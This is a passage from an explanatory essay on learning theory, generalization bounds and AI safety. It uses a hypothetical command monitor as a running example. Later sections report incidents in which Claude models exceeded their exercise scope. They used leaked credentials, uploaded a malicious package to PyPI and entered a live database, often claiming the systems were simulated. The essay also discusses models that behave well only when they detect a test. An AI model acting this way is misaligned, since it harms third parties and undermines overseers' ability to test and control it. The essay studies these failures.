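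A checkpoint that has learned more tends to do better on every test set, so simply correlating the seven results would mislead. Boglioni and colleagues therefore fitted a curve for each unfamiliar test set that predicts accuracy there from accuracy on the familiar test. The partial correlation between two unfamiliar test sets is the correlation between their residuals, the differences between each checkpoint's actual and predicted accuracy. When it is positive, checkpoints that do better than predicted on one test set tend to do so on the other.

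The study found no general pattern. The partial correlation between the same two test sets could be positive for one model and negative for another, and larger models did not show stronger correlations. One OPT model with 30 billion parameters scored 86.0% on one unfamiliar test set and 49.7% on another, where guessing would give 50%. The study covers a single language task and models that are small by 2026 standards. Still, its results suggest that engineers who choose the checkpoint that best resists one simulated attack may be wrong to assume that it will also best resist others. Boglioni and colleagues recommend testing on several unfamiliar sets.

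### Learning rates that carry over to larger networks

This kind of theory has had its best practical success with the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments during training. A poor choice can ruin a training run, and trying many values on a model with billions of parameters is too expensive. Developers would like to find the best value on a small network and reuse it on a large one, but this fails under the standard setup. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), the best learning rate for a simple image classifier shifted about tenfold as its width, the number of units in each layer, grew from 256 to 8,192.

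A small network with one input x and n hidden units shows why. It multiplies x by weights U₁ to Uₙ, multiplies each result by the matching weight from V₁ to Vₙ, and adds up the products. One training step changes each V by an amount proportional to the matching U, so the new output contains a term proportional to U₁² + … + Uₙ². Because this is a sum of n positive numbers, it grows with n, and a step size that changes a narrow network's output slightly can change a wide network's output far too much.

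The maximal update parameterization (μP) corrects for this. It divides the learning rate for the V weights by n, which turns the sum into an average whose size no longer depends on the width. Similar corrections in the other layers let each layer learn a comparable amount at any width.

With μP, the best learning rate for a classifier of width 128 was also the best at width 8,192. *Tensor Programs V* then tuned a language model with 40 million parameters and copied its settings to one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took only 7% as much compute as the large model's pretraining.

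A developer can use μP to find the learning rate that will reduce training loss most in a wider network of the same design, but not to predict how low the loss will go or what the network will do in use. Settings that mainly affect the gap between training data and new data, such as weight decay, do not transfer in the same way. *Tensor Programs V* also cautions that the method may not be enough for fine-tuning on small datasets, which might well apply to a monitor trained on 50,000 commands.

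Theorists are still working out why the transfer works. Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, gave the first proof, for simplified networks that only multiply and add. As these networks widen, the best learning rate settles at a value above zero under μP but not under the standard setup. Simon and colleagues, who count the transfer among the successes of theory, acknowledge that results about infinite width do not fully explain it at practical sizes. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, found that μP's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of language model training. After that, weight decay keeps the updates comparable across widths. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites further research showing that developers must adjust weight decay for the transfer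 to last.

This history gives some support to the case for rankings. Developers saved a great deal of money by using a correct ordering of learning rates, even though the accepted explanation for that ordering was at best incomplete. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) describes how the method has spread to other optimizers and network designs.

### What a ranking can do for a safety case

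A ranking doesn't show how safe each monitor is, so the best of the twenty may still be too dangerous to install. Defenders of rankings reply that the engineers can rank the monitors first and test the winner afterwards. If they pick the winner using a measure computed from the training data, the test on the 5,000 commands they set aside keeps its margin of 1.7 percentage points, because those commands played no part in the choice.

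This procedure is sound, but it saves the engineers little, because they could test all twenty monitors on the same 5,000 commands and install the one with the fewest errors. Testing twenty candidates instead of one raises the margin only from 1.7 points to 2.4, and the test is far more trustworthy than any known measure. A ranking is more useful when each candidate requires a full training run, as with the learning rate of a very large model, because without a good theory the engineers would have to guess.

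A second difficulty is that models may rank differently by task error than by harm. Say that 100 of the 100,000 commands the agents propose each day are destructive. One monitor blocks 1,000 harmless commands and lets 20 destructive ones through, an error rate of about 1%. Another blocks 3,000 harmless commands and lets one destructive command through, an error rate of about 3%. Even a perfect ranking by error rate would put the first monitor ahead, although it lets through 20 times as many destructive commands.

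Defenders can answer that the method does not require task error, and that engineers could look for a measure that ranks monitors by how many destructive commands they miss. That is right in principle, but none of the comparisons described here scored a measure against harmful behavior. The results of Boglioni and colleagues give some reason for doubt, since even within one language task, doing unexpectedly well on one test set did not reliably predict doing well on another. Such a measure would also be hard to validate for rare harms. Dziugaite and colleagues had to discard over 90% of their comparisons between widths because they could not distinguish the differences from noise, and differences between monitors that each miss a handful of commands would be even harder to detect.

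Selection can also make a measure unreliable. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of the support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. Its training rule picks the smallest weights that meet a fixed requirement, which allows a valid bound to use the size of the weights. Shrinking all the weights in proportion after training lowers the number the formula gives, but the boundary and every decision stay the same, and the guarantee no longer applies. Engineers who tuned their training recipe to improve the monitor's weight norm might likewise lower the number without improving the monitor.

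Picking one of twenty ordinary training runs puts much less optimization pressure on a measure than training a network to score well on it. In the selection test of Nakai and colleagues, choosing by sharpness still clearly beat choosing at random. There is also good evidence that optimizing directly for flatness can help, since Zhang and Louis note that a training method designed to find flat solutions typically improves accuracy. That doesn't show whether sharpness still ranks networks correctly once training has made all of them flat. It is also hard to interpret a case where direct optimization brings no improvement because, as Jiang and colleagues point out, the inductive bias of ordinary training can't simply be switched off. An added penalty on a measure may do nothing because the measure is irrelevant, or because training was already keeping it low.

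## The case for causal explanations of what training produces

Engineers can certify a monitor, or rank it against nineteen others, without knowing what it learned from the log. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that alignment depends on this knowledge. They note that developers influence a model's behavior by showing it examples of good answers, rewarding it for outputs that people prefer, or training it to follow written principles. All of these methods work by changing the data the model learns from. Hoogland (2025) adds in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* that the same training procedures produce a model's abilities. Learning to predict the next word of internet text gives a model general knowledge, and doing the same with sample conversations turns it into an assistant.

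Training data shape the network's internal structure, meaning the features it detects and the algorithms it runs. This structure determines what the network does in new situations. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues compare AI developers to chemical engineers, who also mix ingredients under controlled conditions but, unlike AI developers, know in advance what properties the product will have.

AI developers don't know this because many different structures can fit the same data. One monitor might search for the word "delete", while another works out what a command would do to the files. The two could give nearly identical verdicts on the log but opposite verdicts on a command that overwrites the backups. More test commands from the same source would hardly help tell them apart. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that confidence in alignment requires an account of how data shape a network's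 structure and how that structure produces behavior. Such an account would let researchers infer a trained network's structure ("learning to read") and choose data that produce the structure they want ("learning to write").

### How a simpler solution can win

Their main example of how data shape structure comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed for over two decades. Most of its results concern Bayesian inference rather than ordinary training, which adjusts one network step by step. A Bayesian learner gives every possible setting of the parameters a weight, which depends on how plausible the setting was beforehand and how well it predicts the data. Together these weights form the posterior. The theory compares the total weight in the region around one solution with the total weight around another.

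That total depends on how well the best setting in the region fits the data and on how many nearby settings fit almost as well. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures the second. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) defines it using the volume of settings whose loss is within a small margin r of the solution's own loss. As r shrinks, this volume shrinks in proportion to r^λ.

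Suppose a network has a single parameter w and its loss is w². The settings within the margin lie between −√r and √r, so their range is proportional to r^(1/2) and λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the basin is flatter and λ is 1/4. A parameter that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ. When the data fully constrain all d parameters of a network, λ is d/2. A low λ therefore means a broad basin and a simple solution, in the sense that the data constrain few of the parameters.

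Let ℓ(u) be the average loss per example at solution u, and n the number of examples. In Bayesian inference, the weight of a setting is proportional to e^(−n × loss), so the best setting in the region contributes e^(−nℓ(u)). A neighboring setting whose loss is higher by 1/n has its weight cut by a factor of e, and settings with still higher losses soon stop mattering. The settings that count are therefore those within a margin of about 1/n, and their volume is proportional to (1/n)^λ. Multiplying the two factors and taking the negative logarithm gives the region's total, apart from smaller terms:

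n·ℓ(u) + λ(u)·ln n

The region with the lower total has more of the posterior weight. The loss term grows steadily with every example, while the complexity term grows more and more slowly.

Now compare u with a rival solution v that is more accurate but more complex. If v's loss is lower by Δℓ and its coefficient is higher by Δλ, the simpler solution u has more weight as long as

n / ln n < Δλ / Δℓ

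The right-hand side is 5,000 when the complexity difference is 50, which corresponds to 100 more pinned-down parameters, and the loss difference is 0.01. The left-hand side reaches that value when n is about 54,500.

| Examples | Penalty on u for higher loss (0.01n) | Penalty on v for complexity (50 ln n) | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 461 | e^361 to 1 for the simpler solution |
| 50,000 | 500 | 541 | e^41 to 1 for the simpler solution |
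| 54,500 | 545 | 545 | About even |
| 60,000 | 600 | 550 | e^50 to 1 for the more accurate solution |

The posterior switches abruptly from near certainty in one solution to near certainty in the other within 10,000 examples, because e^41 is more than 10^17.

The server company trained its monitor on 50,000 commands. Suppose u is the shortcut, the "delete" rule, and v is the intended solution, the ability to work out what a command does. The loss difference of 0.01 could come from 100 destructive commands that don't contain "delete", if the shortcut gives the correct label a probability of under 1% for each of them. The shortcut would misclassify about an extra 0.2% of new commands from the same source. Nearly all of the posterior weight would be on the shortcut, even though the log would contain 100 counterexamples to it and the intended solution would fit the log better.

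Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues fear the same outcome for alignment. Even if the intended behavior fit a developer's data better than any other, training could produce a simpler behavior that complies in most cases. They imagine a constitution thousands of pages long, which would offer many such shortcuts. They also warn that pruning or rounding a network after training makes the problem worse, because it trades accuracy for simplicity. If they are right, compressing a model to get a tighter certificate could make it more likely to rely on a shortcut.

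In this example, 10,000 more commands would have solved the problem, but they would not have helped if the two solutions had fitted the log equally well. In that case, as *Patterning* (2026) explains, the coefficient alone determines which solution the posterior favors. With a complexity difference of 50, doubling the data multiplies the odds favoring the simpler solution by 2^50, about 10^15. If every destructive command in the log had contained "delete", a larger log of the same kind would only have strengthened the preference for the shortcut, and the engineers would have needed different data.

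### From Bayesian inference to gradient descent

Real networks learn by gradient descent, which follows one path through the possible settings instead of weighing them all. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues therefore need a further hypothesis, that training tends to find the solutions a Bayesian posterior would favor, with the number of training steps in place of n. They cite an experiment in which small transformers first approached a solution with a low estimated coefficient and later settled on one with a higher coefficient, as the hypothesis predicts. The simpler solution generalized, while the more complex one memorized its training tasks. The mechanism's preference for simplicity can therefore help or harm, depending on which solution the developer wants.

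The formula may also be inaccurate. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* says that it becomes exact as the data grow without limit, but that its errors at realistic amounts of data could be very large in networks with many parameters. In the monitor example, the two penalties at 50,000 commands differ by only 41, so an error of that size in the omitted terms could reverse the result.

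Applying the theory to a particular network requires a value for λ. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) derives exact formulas for λ in some shallow networks, but researchers have to estimate it for larger ones. They repeatedly make random changes to the trained parameters, favoring changes that keep the loss low, and average the resulting increase in loss. According to Ji and colleagues, researchers have applied this and related methods to language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores another model's answers.

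Ji and colleagues also found a serious problem with these estimates. In a model with a billion parameters, the standard method moved each weight by several times its own size. This changed the model's predictions, so the estimate no longer described the neighborhood of the trained solution. Restrictions tight enough to prevent this made the estimate reflect only the restrictions themselves.

Ji and colleagues devised a method limited to conditions where the predictions hold and tested it on Pythia-1B, a small open language model. They first found by experiment which of the model's 144 components help it match closing brackets to opening ones. Then they compared this mechanism with the shape of the loss at 154 points in training. When a component became more important for matching brackets, the loss around its parameters tended to become steeper, with a median correlation of 0.51. Much of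 this correlation reflected a trend across the whole model. Such measurements might help show when a mechanism is forming, but as Ji and colleagues acknowledge, they are not enough to identify the computation behind a change.

Hoogland describes how the theory might extend to situations outside the training distribution. If the mix of data changes slightly, say with a little more code and less encyclopedia text, any measurable property of the model should change roughly in proportion. The constant of proportionality is called a susceptibility. For larger changes, the calculation needs further terms, and Hoogland hopes that a few will be enough. That hope is reasonable when the commands that agents issue change gradually, but much less so when a user deliberately searches for a command the monitor will miss.

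### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues also want an account of what training does and why, but they expect it to consist of quantitative laws. They call this field "learning mechanics" and see singular learning theory as a different set of tools for the same goal.

One of their examples concerns sharpness, here meaning the curvature of the loss in its steepest direction. When gradient descent uses the whole dataset at every step, with a learning rate η, sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and stays there. Above that value, each step overshoots by more than the last. The growing oscillations push the network toward a flatter region, which lowers the sharpness. Theorists' predictions of this behavior closely match experiments, but nobody can yet explain quantitatively why sharpness rises in realistic networks in the first place.

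This work makes the kind of average-case predictions that Simon and colleagues prefer to worst-case bounds. Such predictions describe the networks that training normally produces, but they give no guarantees about unusual networks or unusual inputs, and a safety case may depend on either.

Simon and colleagues make modest claims for safety. They argue that governments will probably need to regulate AI in some form, and that it is hard to regulate a technology nobody can clearly describe. A good theory could identify the quantities that matter. It could also help interpretability, the study of mechanisms inside trained networks, by showing when its assumptions hold, such as the assumption that each feature corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity. They say that learning mechanics by itself will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning. They think of it as the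 physics of deep learning, with interpretability as its biology and the study of models' goals and personalities as its psychology.

### Why predicting loss does not explain behavior

The best-known laws of this kind are scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its size, the amount of data and the computing power used in training. Loss is an average over a vast number of predictions, so many irregularities in particular abilities cancel out. This is partly why loss is predictable, but it also means we can infer little about any one behavior from it. In the monitor example, the shortcut and the intended solution differ in loss by 0.01, so a law that predicted the monitor's loss to within 0.02 would be very accurate but could not show which of the two the monitor had learned.

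Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, show how much networks with similar losses can differ. They trained 278 small transformers on statements about the distances and other geometric relations between 5,175 cities. The cities appeared only as code numbers, so each network had to learn the map from these statements. The runs differed only in their random starting weights and data order, and their final losses all fell within a 5% band.

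Yang and Park then fine-tuned every network on a new task about angles. Each fine-tuning question involved only cities in the Americas or only cities in the rest of the world, and the test questions mixed the two. Accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Of the 27 networks with the lowest loss before fine-tuning, only two were among the 15 that generalized best, which is about what random choice would give. Accuracy on new questions of the fine-tuning kind didn't reliably predict accuracy on the mixed questions either, since many networks did well on the former and badly on the latter.

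To find the cause, Yang and Park took two networks that had generalized badly and trained them to reproduce the internal activity of a network that had generalized well. After fine-tuning, the two networks scored 28% and 27% on the mixed questions. When they were trained to reproduce the good network's outputs instead, they stayed at about 7%. The ability therefore depended on how the good network represented the cities internally, and copying its outputs wasn't enough to transfer that. Yang and Park found the same benefit from copying internal activity in two small language models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters.

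*Nexus* (2026) reports a smaller gap between loss and ability in larger models. A model with 3 billion parameters trained with the paper's new optimizer had a pretraining loss of 1.602 and an average accuracy of 40.3% on other tasks. A model of the same size trained with a standard optimizer had almost the same loss, 1.607, but its average accuracy was 37.4%.

These results support the claim that internal structure matters, but they complicate the claim that data determine it. Yang and Park's networks learned from the same kind of data and still formed different maps. Good results depended on the combination of starting weights and data order, and neither the weights nor the order from a good combination helped reliably in other combinations. Hoogland argues that data matter most because networks with different designs often learn very similar representations from the same data. Simon and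 colleagues cite evidence that this similarity increases as models get larger and more capable, though the finding depends on how researchers measure similarity. Chance may therefore matter less in the largest models, but a safety case would need evidence of that for the model in question.

### What the UK AI Security Institute wants from a theory

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) argues in *Learning Theory*, part of its research agenda, that most current explanations of failures in unfamiliar situations "amount to post-hoc stories", such as the story that a model relied on a brittle shortcut. AISI wants quantitative theories that could have predicted the failure. By that standard, the work of the researcher who noticed the word "delete" is valuable only because she predicted the overwritten backups before anyone tried the command.

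AISI also wants forecasts during training. If researchers could tell when a model is likely to develop a tendency to scheme, or which learning-rate schedule will lead to harmful behavior, developers could intervene before they spent the money or caused the harm. AISI asks whether the local learning coefficient, measured during training, can predict sudden changes in a model's abilities or honesty. This is an open question, and the measurement problems that Ji and colleagues found will make it harder to answer for large models.

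AISI's position on data is close to that of Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues. AISI says that understanding precisely how training data determine behavior is probably necessary for high assurance that a training method will produce safe AI. It wants to be able to predict that including a particular body of text will reliably lead to a particular behavior, and eventually to work backwards from a list of desired properties to a dataset. It also asks how much a model's behavior varies with the order in which it sees the data, and whether two kinds of data can together produce a behavior that neither produces alone. Either effect could make prediction difficult, and if interactions between kinds of data are common, studying each dataset separately will not be enough.

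AISI now funds some of this work. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it announced the first grants from a £27 million program, including one to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford. They are testing an optimizer designed to sample solutions from a known probability distribution. For a network trained this way, researchers would no longer have to guess how closely gradient descent resembles Bayesian inference. The project will also examine whether developers can steer training toward complex, aligned solutions rather than simpler, misaligned ones.

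### Steam engines and the case for experiment

Some researchers doubt that alignment needs any of this theory. Developers built today's AI with very little understanding of how structure leads to generalization, and the alignment methods they found by experiment may keep working. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer with the history of the steam engine. Engineers improved it by tinkering until they pushed it to extreme temperatures and pressures, which caused fatal accidents. They argue that a deeper theory of heat then became necessary for safety.

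Hoogland's more detailed version of this history gives the argument less support. In 1817 a steamboat's boiler exploded at Norwich and killed ten people. A parliamentary committee recommended safety valves, pressure tests before use, and wrought iron instead of cast iron. These first safety measures came from experience and required no theory of heat. Thermodynamics came decades later and helped engineers understand and extend their machines.

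Still, boilers were easier to test than AI systems are. Boiler engineers knew that pressure was the danger, so they could test a boiler well above its working pressure and be fairly confident that it would hold at lower pressures. Nobody knows of a similar quantity for the monitor. It might judge a million difficult commands correctly and fail on an easy one that lacks the word "delete". To choose the right tests, the engineers need some idea of what the monitor relies on, and the third researcher's explanation gave them one.

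Learning from accidents also requires that the early ones be survivable. Parliament could respond to the Norwich explosion because the loss was limited to ten lives. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also mention nuclear power, which could not run safely without nuclear physics and thermodynamics. Nuclear power is the better comparison for systems whose first serious failure could be a catastrophe, but the history of the steam engine is a fair argument for starting with experiments when a system's failures are small and easy to notice.

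### Whether large models are too complicated to understand

Other critics accept that understanding would help but doubt that anyone can achieve it in time. They would rather work on safeguards during use and on policy. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concede that the degree of understanding needed for safety may well be out of reach, but they reply that sparse autoencoders have already found rich, interpretable structure in large language models. They add that larger models may even be easier to interpret if they converge on simpler, shared structures.

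Simon and colleagues point out that neural networks are unusually easy to study because researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient, but the interactions are complicated. They do not expect a complete theory of language models soon, but they think theories of small parts can be useful before then, as the rules for setting learning rates have been. In response to the suggestion that AI will understand itself before people do, they say they expect human scientists to work with AI on the problem. They argue that people will need a theory they can read themselves unless they trust AI systems to do all the policing.

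Researchers have made limited progress so far. Ji and colleagues note that researchers still explain mechanisms by hand, for one task and one stage of training at a time. Their account covers bracket matching in a model that gets only 59.5% of closing brackets right. The server company would need to understand how a far more capable system recognizes a dangerous command. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning makes the problem harder, because the model's actions determine what data it sees next.

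However, a safety argument doesn't always need a complete explanation. Finding that the monitor relied on a single word was enough reason not to install it. Showing that a monitor is safe is much harder, because the engineers would need reason to believe that no other dangerous shortcut remains. Partial explanations are therefore more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out.

### Whether the favored solutions are the wanted ones

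Joar Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalize well. The theory shows that solutions with a low learning coefficient come to dominate the posterior. But a low coefficient means only that many nearby parameter settings do almost equally well. Whether those settings compute a simple function depends on how the network turns parameters into functions, which the theory largely leaves out.

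Skalse's example is a machine with 15 parameters that learns polynomials up to the fourth degree. The constant term is one parameter, the coefficient of x is the product of two, the coefficient of x² is the product of three, and so on up to five for x⁴, so many parameter settings give the same curve. The machine is trained on one data point, (1, 1). Skalse argues that the curve x⁴ then has the lowest learning coefficient, although simpler curves pass through the same point. The machine meets the theory's assumptions but would still generalize badly from small amounts of data.

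Daniel Murfet, who co-wrote *You Are What You Eat*, replied in the comments that he wasn't sure this particular machine behaves as Skalse says, but he agreed that someone could build one that does. He said the coefficient measures how complex a function is for a given network to represent, and a function that looks simple to a person may be complex for the network. In his view, singular learning theory comes close to explaining how models with far more parameters than data can generalize, but it is far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. Skalse said that this was precisely his criticism. Murfet also thought the theory's present value was in studying emergent structure and sudden changes during training, and Skalse agreed that it could help there.

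Skalse prefers a different explanation, in which randomly chosen parameters are exponentially more likely to give a simple function than a complex one, and gradient descent behaves roughly like random sampling among the parameter settings that fit the data. The bound that Zhang and Louis favor rests on a similar idea. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replied that this research could count as part of singular learning theory and could be related to the learning coefficient. Skalse thinks low coefficients almost certainly do go with simplicity in real neural networks, but he objects that the theory doesn't prove it.

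Even a proof would leave the main safety problem open. The rule "block any command that contains 'delete'" is simple by almost any measure, but it is the wrong rule. Skalse's criticism therefore does little to weaken the warning about shortcuts, which doesn't assume that the favored solution is good. It does more to weaken the hope of using the theory for assurance. The formula compares two solutions after someone has specified both and measured their coefficients and losses. The server company's engineers have the monitor that training produced but not the one they meant to train, so they can't calculate the difference. They would still have to look inside their monitor to find out which rule it learned.

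## Why guarantees on the training distribution leave alignment open

The engineers can't use a generalization bound to find out which rule their monitor learned either, and a tighter bound would not help. Suppose two monitors give the same verdict on every command outside some set S, and a command from the training distribution falls in S with probability p. Their error rates on that distribution then differ by at most p. A sample of n commands contains nothing from S with probability at least 1 − np, and in that case the two monitors get identical scores. If p is far below 1/n, the sample will almost certainly not separate them, and even bounds that exactly matched their true error rates would be nearly equal. Yet one monitor may be right on every command in S while the other is wrong on all of them.

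Alignment researchers worry about two policies (rules for what to do in each situation) that have the same relationship: "be moral" and "appear moral while being trained". Both prescribe the same action in every training situation, so p is zero. Even if a developer collected a trillion examples and proved the tightest possible bound, it would be equally true of both policies. A compression bound might differ between them because one has a longer description, but both values would be limits on the same true error rate.

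*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) traces this puzzle to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who posed it in 1946 and later coined the word "grue" for things that are green until some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far fits "green" and "grue" equally well. In machine learning, inductive bias determines which of these equally well-fitting rules a model learns, which is why Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider standard testing insufficient for assurances of safety.

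In 2022, researchers demonstrated the problem in reinforcement learning and called it goal misgeneralization. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes the best-known case, a video game called CoinRun in which an agent has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent ignored it and went to the right-hand wall, still jumping over gaps and avoiding enemies. Getting the coin and going to the right-hand wall had earned the same reward in every training level.

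### From training error to deployment error

Often p is tiny rather than zero. Say that one command in a million from the training distribution changes the backup settings. The server company then gives its agents a new storage tool, and the share rises to one in a hundred. The monitor has a certificate that its error rate is at most 0.1% on the training distribution. If it gets every backup command wrong, that adds only 0.0001 percentage points to that rate, so the certificate can still be valid. In deployment it then errs on at least 1% of commands, or 1,000 a day at the company's usual volume. The engineers probably had no warning, because a log of 50,000 commands from the training distribution has a 95% chance of containing no backup command.

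A general rule connects the two error rates. Let W be the largest ratio, over all situations, of the probability in deployment to the probability in training. The deployment error rate is the total deployment probability of the situations that the monitor gets wrong. Each of those probabilities is at most W times the corresponding training probability, so

deployment error ≤ W · ε

In the example, W is 10⁻² / 10⁻⁶, or 10,000. Multiplying it by an ε of 0.1% gives a limit of 1,000%, which is vacuous. To guarantee a deployment error of at most 1%, the engineers would need to certify an ε of one in a million, which takes about three million labeled test commands with no mistakes (with δ at 5%). If a situation occurs in deployment but could not occur in training, W is infinite and no certificate is good enough.

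The rule is pessimistic because it covers the case where all the errors fall where the ratio is largest. Aaronson and colleagues use a less pessimistic quantity, the weight ratio ρ(ε). This is the smallest ratio of training to deployment probability among sets of situations with a deployment probability of at least ε. The amount of data needed to guarantee a deployment error of at most ε grows roughly as 1/(ρ(ε)·ε).

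If the engineers can tolerate a deployment error of 2%, any set that makes up at least 2% of deployment commands has to include many ordinary ones, and ρ is about 0.5. If they can tolerate only 0.1%, the backup commands alone are a large enough set, and ρ drops to 0.0001. The stricter guarantee requires about 100,000 times as much data. In this example, the guarantee is practical only when it is loose enough to let the monitor fail on every backup command.

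### New circumstances

Distribution shift arises most obviously when a system encounters something new in the world. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a language model in which the resulting failure is easy to see. They labeled copies of the same multiple-choice questions "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", then fine-tuned a small open model on 1,500 transcripts by two invented characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the reverse. After this stage, the model answered as each character about half the time.

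Next, they applied reinforcement learning to questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under label A but fell from 40% to zero under label B, although the questions were identical. The model still had the ability to answer them, but training had selected Alice because she earned more reward, and Alice refused to answer under label B. A certificate for label A would have been valid throughout, and would have improved while accuracy under label B fell to zero.

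Barzdukas and colleagues planted this flaw on purpose, so the experiment shows that such a failure can happen, but not how often it happens. The same pattern appeared in models with up to 27 billion parameters, and also when two different question sets replaced the artificial labels. *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* describes less contrived cases, in which fine-tuning on a very narrow set of examples changed models' behavior far outside that set, in ways that would have been hard to predict from the examples.

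### Agents that change their own circumstances

An agent also causes distribution shift by acting. Each command it issues changes the files, permissions and text it will work from next, and after several hundred steps it may be in a situation that no tester thought of.

This happened in four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026. Claude models gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises that required them to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The models were told that the exercise was a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

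In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 found working credentials within its first 30 or so actions and used them to reach the real internet. It decided to publish a malicious software package that the fictional target might install. After more than a thousand further actions, mostly to get an email address and an account, it uploaded the package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's live database.

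Anthropic later replayed the run from points just before harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the most recent item in its context, but only 55% of the time one turn later and 40% three turns later. The instruction still applied, and the only change was the added record of the model continuing its work.

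A test that gave the reminder and checked the next action would have measured 90% obedience, which is correct for that situation but misleading for a run of a thousand actions. The W in the rule is also harder to determine for an agent than for a spam filter. An agent's actions partly determine the situations it meets, so each new version has its own deployment distribution, which the engineers can't estimate from a list of the tasks they plan to assign.

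### Behavior that depends on being tested

A model may also behave differently because it has recognized a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) recounts 2025 research showing that frontier models can tell evaluation transcripts from those of ordinary use. One outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, the situations it recognizes as real use have zero probability among the tests. W is then infinite, and further tests of the same kind cannot reduce it.

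In the 2026 incidents, by contrast, the models treated real systems as a test and behaved worse because of it, or at least gave that as their reason. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each output the model had received during the incident, without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labeled the evidence as real at only about 1% of its actions, and otherwise explained the evidence away or ignored it.

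The model's stated belief about whether the target was real may not have driven its actions. Anthropic edited the transcript at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the malicious package, adding signs that the target was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the added signs. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was live on the public internet ended the attempts to upload by the original route, and in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to upload instead. More realistic tests would therefore help less than hoped, since a model can write that a situation is probably real and still go ahead.

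Anthropic also built a simulated exercise with no solution inside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, which are both newer models. In every harmful run, the model had written that the environment or the people in it were fake. These rates probably overstate how often the behavior would occur in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke it. The models were also right that the exercise was simulated, so it is hard to say what they would have done in a real situation.

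The training records showed no single root cause, but one finding closely fits the underdetermination argument. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model excused a reckless or dishonest act on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated, which was true. In those episodes, a policy that acts recklessly only in simulations would have looked the same as one that acts recklessly whenever it can call something a simulation.

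Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for internet access and found no incidents of similar severity beyond these four, which comprise seven runs. Because the transcripts came from many unrelated tasks, seven in 481 million isn't the error rate for any particular kind of task, but it illustrates how a failure can be very rare across a huge record and still be common under certain conditions. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity test that had no solution in scope and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It calls building evaluations that represent deployment an open research problem.

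### A theorem that allows the distribution to change

Some researchers have tried to prove guarantees that still hold when the distribution shifts. Aaronson and colleagues observe that most of what changes between training and deployment doesn't matter. Their theorem treats an input as a list of n features, or separate pieces of information, and assumes that the right answer depends on at most k of them. The learned rule must also use at most k features and must fit every training example. The number of examples needed grows with k·log n rather than with n. Given that many examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule's error is at most ε on every deployment distribution that meets one condition.

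The condition is that the features used by either the learned rule or the correct rule have the same joint distribution in deployment as in training. There are at most 2k such features, and the others may change in any way. A relaxed version allows an imperfect match if the weight ratio on those features is at least r, but it needs roughly 1/r times as many examples.

A learned rule can fail in deployment even when the features used by the correct rule stay the same. Suppose the right answer is the value of feature 1, and feature 2 is 0 throughout training. A rule that copies feature 1 when feature 2 is 0 and reverses it when feature 2 is 1 fits the training data perfectly. If feature 2 is always 1 in deployment, the rule is always wrong. The rule "appear moral while being trained" has this form, with "training is over" as feature 2. The theorem doesn't exclude such a rule, but it identifies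 exactly which change would make it fail.

Using census data, Aaronson and colleagues also trained a simple statistical model on Californians to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, then tested it on Texans.

| Columns of data used | Accuracy on new Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
|---|---|---|
| About 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| About 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The model that did nearly ten points worse in Texas looked slightly better on the Californian results alone. The result is good evidence that relying on fewer features can help under an ordinary distribution shift. It doesn't test the theorem, because the researchers compared the two states one feature at a time and did not know which features the correct rule uses.

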